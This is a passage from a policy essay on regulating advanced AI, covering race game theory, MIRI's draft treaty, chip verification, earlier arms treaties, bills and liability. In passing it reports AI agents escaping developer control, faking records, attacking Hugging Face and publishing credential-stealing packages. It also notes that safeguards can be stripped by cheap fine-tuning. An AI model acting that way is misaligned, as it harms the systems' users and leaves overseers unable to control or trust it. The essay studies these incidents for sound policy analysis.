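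National law might be enough for a while if export controls and very strong security kept the best chips and models in America. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the US government could then control the most advanced AI by itself, at least in the short term. But that security may not exist. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American companies' models.

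### Racing out of fear

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Using invented numbers, say that winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. If both hold back, each gets 60 because they avoid the downsides of racing. A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
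|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| A races | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

A gets more by racing whether B holds back (100 instead of 60) or races (50 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both race and get 50 each, although both would get 60 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

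Now suppose any race carries a 30% risk that people lose control of the winner's superintelligence, leaving both countries with a payoff of −100. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | −30, 40 |
| A races | 40, −30 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, as it would at any risk above 20%. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because B has already exposed A to the disaster and racing gives A a chance of winning. A should hold back only if it is more than about 64% sure that B will. With five rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is only 59%. A treaty therefore has to cover every serious developer, and inspections have to make each one confident about the others.

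If both countries were certain that the winner would lose control, both would expect to lose 100 in any race and neither would have a reason to start one. Near-certainty of disaster would therefore make strict limits much easier to keep, but only if both countries shared it. A country that thought it could control superintelligence would still be tempted to race.

A country may also see losing to its rival as no better than losing control. If losing the race also counts as a loss of 100, A has to be about 78% sure that B will hold back before it does so itself. But competition may make developers careless. In the second table, if A joining the race raised the risk from 30% to more than about 53%, A would do better to hold back even if B raced.

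### What a race could cost, and the case for one

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races could lose, provoke a war, or help build something that nobody controls. A war might start because one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive lead. AI's abilities are harder to measure than missile stocks, which can be counted from the air, so each side might misjudge who was ahead. Governments short of time might also hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that either power would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that still looks harmless, but think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The existing dispute over Taiwan is more dangerous because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

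They consider loss of control the most serious danger. A race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever drops precautions first. If many developers can build superintelligence, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, though most surely had no chance of reaching it.

Supporters of racing think that losing would be worse than racing. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because leading countries can shape its rules and norms. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that American military, economic and scientific leadership may depend on having the most powerful systems. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on alignment and then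 negotiate a safety agreement from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that many things would have to go right for this plan to work. China would have to let America get far ahead without attacking, and then either accept American terms or fall with tolerable losses. The American government would have to want a safety agreement once it was winning, and nobody inside America could be allowed to misuse the monopoly. The plan also needs a long lead, and six months isn't long for a problem that MIRI thinks could take decades to solve.

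It is also unclear whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and no public statements from Beijing that suggest a rush. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says almost all the talk of such a race comes from American companies and officials. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, and China is investing heavily in AI. But if China's leaders would hold back if America did, an American attempt to beat China could cause China to start racing.

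### What a treaty would contain

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft a worldwide moratorium, with principles borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's much more detailed draft limits the number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model, because larger training runs generally produce more capable systems.

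| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban is severe. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. People could still use existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

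Under MIRI's proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of them cost about $500,000. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the banned level of computation. A hidden store of 10,000 would take just over a day, so MIRI wants governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones.

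Limiting chips alone would not be enough because training methods become about three times as efficient every year, according to MIRI's draft. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and eventually home computers might be enough. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. This ban is probably its most controversial part, but without it the limits on chips would have to become stricter every year.

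America and China would lead an executive council, each could check the other independently, and other countries would join over time. Countries that stayed outside would have trouble buying chips. Violators would face sanctions first, and if those failed, members could act to disrupt the forbidden project. Such threats might work against a small country, but they are much less credible against America or China, since neither is likely to attack the other's data centres and risk nuclear war. If one of them cheated, the main penalty would be that the other started racing again.

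MIRI expects the halt to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades. It proposes building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency, and admits the political will doesn't exist.

### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe visits to declared data centres, with security cameras to check that the chips stay there. Most of the more sophisticated methods need years of development.

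| What a government wants to know | How to check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips still there? | Visits and cameras | Possible now |
| Where are chips that nobody can visit? | Chips that prove their location | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
| Are known chips training a large model? | Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
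| Are the records of their work true? | Repeating some of the work in a data centre both sides trust | No such data centre exists |
| Is anyone doing forbidden research? | Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now, but can miss things |

A chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in its answers shows how far away it is. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. Inspectors could also limit data flow, because chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. They could let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow very little data in or out, so that the group could serve users but couldn't join a large training run.

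Hidden chips are the biggest gap. Governments would look for them using sales records, electricity use and intelligence reports, and the small number of suppliers would help. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Even so, governments struggle to track chips today. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped supply China with restricted chips.

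Forbidden research would be harder still to detect, since an idea can be written in a notebook. MIRI responds that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview or watch. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will. They wrote for MIRI, which wants a treaty to be possible, but they acknowledge that much work remains. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about the long run, because they think better methods will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

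Together, these methods could show fairly soon whether declared data centres complied with the rules, but they could not yet rule out a well-funded secret project. In the second table, A needs only 64% confidence in B, so imperfect inspections could be enough to keep both sides in the treaty. Such inspections would be less reassuring to someone who thinks a single violation would kill everyone.

### Three earlier treaties

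In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is one reason the number is lower than he feared, along with American security guarantees and the difficulty of making the weapons. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections, and in return they got help with civilian nuclear power. Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which countries could import advanced chips only if they accepted safety inspections.

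Like enriched uranium, AI chips are expensive, hard to make and possible to count. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five leading powers keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would most restrict the countries that are ahead in AI. And inspectors missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq that was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

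The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these precedents. Every country has joined, and together they have eliminated almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals, as with AI chips. But industry soon had substitutes to sell, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poor ones pay for the change. Violations can also be detected in the atmosphere, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace. When factories in eastern China secretly used a banned gas, scientists noticed the effect, and emissions fell after they published the evidence in 2018. Specialised AI could provide some of the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence, but no substitute would give its owner the same military advantage.

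The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, said after he moved to America that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. This is the fear described in the second table, and neither side had inspectors who could have relieved it. AI research is as easy to hide as biological weapons research, but large data centres are harder to hide.

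Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, even a treaty signed within two years would come too late.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of one of the companies in the AI race, publicly called for the race to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers could learn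 a great deal from today's models.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts such agreements.
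3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

This is much weaker than MIRI's treaty. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he says training would continue. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The second step probably wouldn't provide that much time on its own. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. After a year, the Chinese catch up, and the Americans are where they would otherwise have been after six months. The slowdown has delayed AI by six months, the length of the original lead. A gentler slowdown would produce the same delay over a longer period. To gain a year or two, America would need a longer lead, perhaps through tighter controls on chips, or an agreement with China.

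Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the essay, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, the think tank IFP reports. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Yet in November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a vastly superior intelligence.

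Executives who sincerely want everybody to slow down would still build ever stronger models, because each loses by going first, as the first table shows. It is reasonable to be suspicious of executives who call for a slowdown while they keep building, but their statements can't show whether they would obey a binding rule, which only a government can set.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has resisted such rules. In September, he brought together executives who signed an agreement that mostly relies on companies to regulate themselves. His administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". But in November, Trump said that he and President Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. That month, he also rejected "any form of globalist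 regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. This response criticises Amodei's tone and his talk of authoritarian rivals, but leaves open whether China would accept limits.

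The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this on television, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. A rule against AI starting a major military operation could prevent a terrible accident, but it would not slow AI development. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, in which America "must stay ahead".

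IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. That seems the most useful thing the dialogue could do now, because the technical work takes years and can start without either side accepting any limits.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in America and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar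 Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, so its sponsors accept that a national ban is not enough.

Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January and will have to be reintroduced. The next Congress will be friendlier to the bill, because Democrats won both houses in November's elections. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need every member of their own party plus 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks overriding a veto would be hard at today's level of concern, even though 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% say it is advancing too slowly.

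The British bill, introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, defines superintelligence by what it could do. The definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the authorities. This avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence, but people may not know that a system meets the definition until it is too late. The bill therefore also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help someone build such a system.

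More than 70 members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the superintelligence ban, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help. This bill was due for its second reading on November 13, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further.

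### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and America, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

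Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. They could start with shared safety measures, a testing system and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot make countries take part, and his term ends on December 31, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted shared regional pools of computing power for poorer countries. That could give them a reason to join, as help with nuclear power did in 1968.

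None of these initiatives is close to strict global regulation. The two bills contain prohibitions, but each would bind only one country. The international efforts set no limits on how capable AI may become, though they do give countries places to negotiate. The politics could change quickly after a serious accident. A treaty would probably have to begin with an understanding between America and China, which other countries could then join.

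Control over the chip supply is the best tool for enforcing a treaty, but it may weaken over time. Wiblin argues that tighter controls on chip exports would give America more leverage if it ever sought a treaty with China. But China is already ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply, as Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Once they catch up, America will have less to offer or withhold, and inspectors will have a second supply chain to monitor.

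## Could weaker measures be enough, and could strict ones do harm?

A treaty that limits AI is unlikely soon, so for now people depend on weaker safeguards: laws (state, national and EU), lawsuits, companies' promises, alignment research and resilience. Anyone who thinks harm is nearly certain without strict global rules has to believe almost all of these will fail. Suppose harm would be 95% likely with no safeguards, and each of these five has a 10% chance of preventing it. If they succeed or fail independently, the probability of harm falls to 0.95 × 0.9⁵, or about 56%. If they all succeed or fail together, it falls only to about 86%.

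Existing safeguards are closer to the second case. Most of the laws require companies to write safety plans and follow them, and regulators rely on the same companies to report what goes wrong.

### Laws that mostly ask for information

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe a new model's risks before releasing it, and protect employees who report dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit starting in January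 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers before the first audits take place.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 only makes companies disclose their intentions. The law doesn't stop them from releasing a dangerous model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across American states, where the strictest bills have failed and bills that match what companies already do have passed.

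The attack on Hugging Face was SB 53's first serious test. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR later found that agents had faked records, which strengthens the case for deception, but a company could still dispute whether it showed a materially higher risk.

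*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. In this case, however, companies and investigators provided the evidence voluntarily. The failure has at least created pressure for reform. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 to cover models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

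The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Its toughest rules for general-purpose models start at about 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's AI Office can inspect companies and charge them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a violation continues, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to this office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* attributes this partly to unclear wording. The Act's definition of a serious incident may cover only physical damage to property, and it is unclear whether the Act applies to models a company uses only internally.

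The Act will also regulate AI in hiring, lending and health insurance, which affects far more people's daily lives than a rule about superintelligence. But in July 2026 the EU postponed these rules until December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU delayed the rules without fixing what she considers overregulation.

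These gaps can be fixed. LawAI recommends that California require a report whenever a model escapes its developer's controls or attacks another computer system, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants the duty to cover all of a developer's models, because as training becomes more efficient, very capable models will soon fall below the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

In November, experts advising Newsom went further and proposed that California be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such powers could make a real difference, because many leading developers are in California. But they are only recommendations so far, and they wouldn't bind a laboratory in China.

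### Suing the developer

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage, because they have to pay for what they cause, and it doesn't require a forecast of what AI will do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had made only 27 cases public, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

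Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation. The suit names two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court order to change its testing would matter much more.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a launch that would earn it $50 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion and launching looks profitable. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, because an insurer would inspect the company before covering it. American nuclear reactor owners have to buy insurance and contribute to a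 shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion. But the Fukushima accident will cost Japan more than $100 billion, and no insurer could pay $20 trillion.

Lawsuits therefore work better against fraud, hacking and bad medical advice than against loss of control over AI. They offer little to someone who loses a job to AI, because replacing a worker with a machine is usually legal.

### Promises and inspectors

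Company safety frameworks typically list dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do if a model develops them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is genuinely worried about AI's dangers but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

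Anthropic's reversal is good evidence that a company's promise to stop unilaterally is fragile, since keeping it may mean losing customers and staff to competitors that continue. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly weakening their commitments, KQED reports. But voluntary restraint can still be useful when a company gives up less by it. For example, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders about two months to fix their software.

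Outside evaluators can check whether companies keep their promises. The public would know much less about the Hugging Face attack without the investigators from METR and Redwood Research. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Karpf doubts that Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside companies would work without government enforcement. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. A METR employee told California's Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories, and CalMatters reports a proposal to have officials, rather than the company, choose the auditor.

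Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, which is only partly fair. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for compulsory testing modelled on aviation and would let the government block a model's release. This would be much stronger than SB 53, but a check before release could not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. To prevent such accidents, inspectors would need access to models during training.

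### Better alignment and a tougher society

Progress in alignment would directly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but only if developers adopted the new methods. If a reliable method made AI 5% more expensive, most companies would probably still use it, because customers don't want agents that cheat. But if it took two extra years, the least careful developer could launch first, and a law would have to make everyone wait. How much global regulation is necessary therefore depends heavily on how much expense and delay safety adds, which nobody yet knows.

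Alignment does little to prevent misuse if people can undo the alignment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke a commercial model's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that training on a few dozen examples can remove the safeguards from downloadable models within minutes.

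Resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defence, doesn't depend on controlling the AI model. Suppose each person infected with an engineered virus would infect three others. If cleaner air, masks and quick testing prevented 70% of infections, each person would infect only 0.9 others and the outbreak would shrink, whoever had made the virus. If each person would otherwise infect ten, these measures would have to prevent more than 90% of infections. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) already mentions several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI.

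Resilience is a good answer to many kinds of misuse but a much weaker one to the disaster MIRI expects, because a hostile superintelligence, unlike a virus, could plan around people's defences. Resilience can also protect incomes. Amodei suggests wage insurance, which would make up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paying job. But fewer than one in five unemployed people worldwide receive any unemployment benefit, so the typical person has much less protection than workers in rich countries.

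### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Some politicians think even these measures go too far. Vice President JD Vance warned in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries gain no security by giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead from deregulation would be brief. He also cites a review of environmental rules that found little harm to competitiveness, and he thinks weaker AI rules would make everyone more vulnerable to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

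The opposing case is that bad rules can cost a lot and achieve little. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state bills impose costs across America that far outweigh their local benefits. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in AI. The Civitas Institute gives the example of a law on chatbots that also covers "world models", which could help make driverless cars safer. If one large state makes this mistake, people elsewhere lose the benefits too.

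Abiri is persuasive about modest rules. AI investment boomed throughout SB 53's first year, so the law can't have been a heavy burden. But environmental rules changed how companies made cars without forbidding better ones, so they are poor evidence about a ban on more capable AI. His point about brief leads also assumes that progress stays fairly steady. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could be decisive. Countries would then have their strongest reason to race when racing was most likely to end in loss of control.

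### What strict limits could cost

Delayed medicine is probably the most serious harm strict limits on AI would do to ordinary people, though how serious depends on whether superintelligence would bring the cures Bostrom hopes for. MIRI's draft would exempt some specialised systems, and other reforms could speed up treatment. According to Amodei, drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators' procedures, and AI could replace some of the tests. If limits on AI delayed a drug's discovery by two years and reform shortened the procedures by two, patients would get the drug at the same time as they would have without either. The limits would still delay treatment, because reform alone would bring the drug two years sooner.

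To enforce a treaty, governments would have to monitor computing. MIRI's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities would affect almost no one at first. But if training methods kept improving at their present rate, the limit would have to shrink to a tenth of one H100, roughly a gaming computer, in less than five years. MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but governments would then have to monitor researchers instead. Gomes favours chips that can prove they comply with the rules and that restrict large unapproved jobs. This could be less intrusive than searching people's files, but someone would have to control the approvals. Gomes accepts that older chips and civil liberties remain problems.

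Limits could also leave a few countries deciding what everyone else may use. According to Gomes, America has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. Most other countries depend on foreign companies or on models they can download and adapt. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the American government barred non-citizens from using Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, so this dependence is already a risk. Gomes proposes an international body somewhat like the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Poorer countries could demand seats on it and a share of computing power in return for joining.

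The design of the rules determines whether they entrench today's leading companies. A ban on AI above a fixed level of capability stops the leaders and lets others catch up. A licence that requires years of expensive tests favours companies that can afford them, which is why Karpf is suspicious when Anthropic asks for testing that it already does. The Illinois law places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This protects small companies, but it could exempt one that has a dangerous model.

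Restrictions may also lead developers to work in secret. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's banned level of training in a little over two days. A global ban would make such chips more valuable to smugglers. But a project large enough to go far beyond today's best models would be hard to hide, and rewards for whistleblowers could make it harder.

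Finally, a pause could be followed by a rush in AI development. Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, so the effective computing power available for training could jump after four years.

| What continues during the pause | Jump when it ends |
|---|---|
| Better chips | 5 times |
| Better chips and growing investment | About 200 times |
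| Better chips, growing investment and better algorithms | About 16,000 times |

Investment would probably slow during a real ban, so the last two figures are likely too high. Still, a pause that stopped only large training runs could be followed by a dangerous jump. A treaty that also restricted chip purchases and research would make the jump smaller but require more surveillance. Governments could also raise the limit gradually. If it rose tenfold a year, even a 16,000-fold increase would take about four years. Amodei would slow progress rather than stop it, which would avoid a sudden restart but leave less time for safety research.

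### Which harms need global rules

National law can't protect a country from a superintelligence that another country loses control of, or from a dangerous model that anyone can download. A country can do much more to protect its workers' incomes and its constitution. People in poor countries are the exception, because they may need help from the countries that own the machines. A limit on AI's capabilities would not provide that help.

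| Harm | Weaker measures that could help | Role of strict global rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Alignment research, inspections during training, incident reports, emergency shutdown | Essential if safety is slow or costly and one uncontrolled system could overpower the rest; otherwise useful |
| Misuse | Model safeguards, liability, DNA screening, software fixes, cleaner air | Essential for models that could help cause mass death if defences can't keep up; little use against models already in circulation |
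| Lower income | Taxes and transfers, wage insurance, shared ownership, foreign aid | Mostly beside the point unless the limits stop AI from replacing workers; tax agreements matter more |
| Lost political power | Human control of police and armies, independent courts, audits for secret loyalties, several AI suppliers | Mostly beside the point unless the limits rule out AGI; a powerful global regulator could make it worse |
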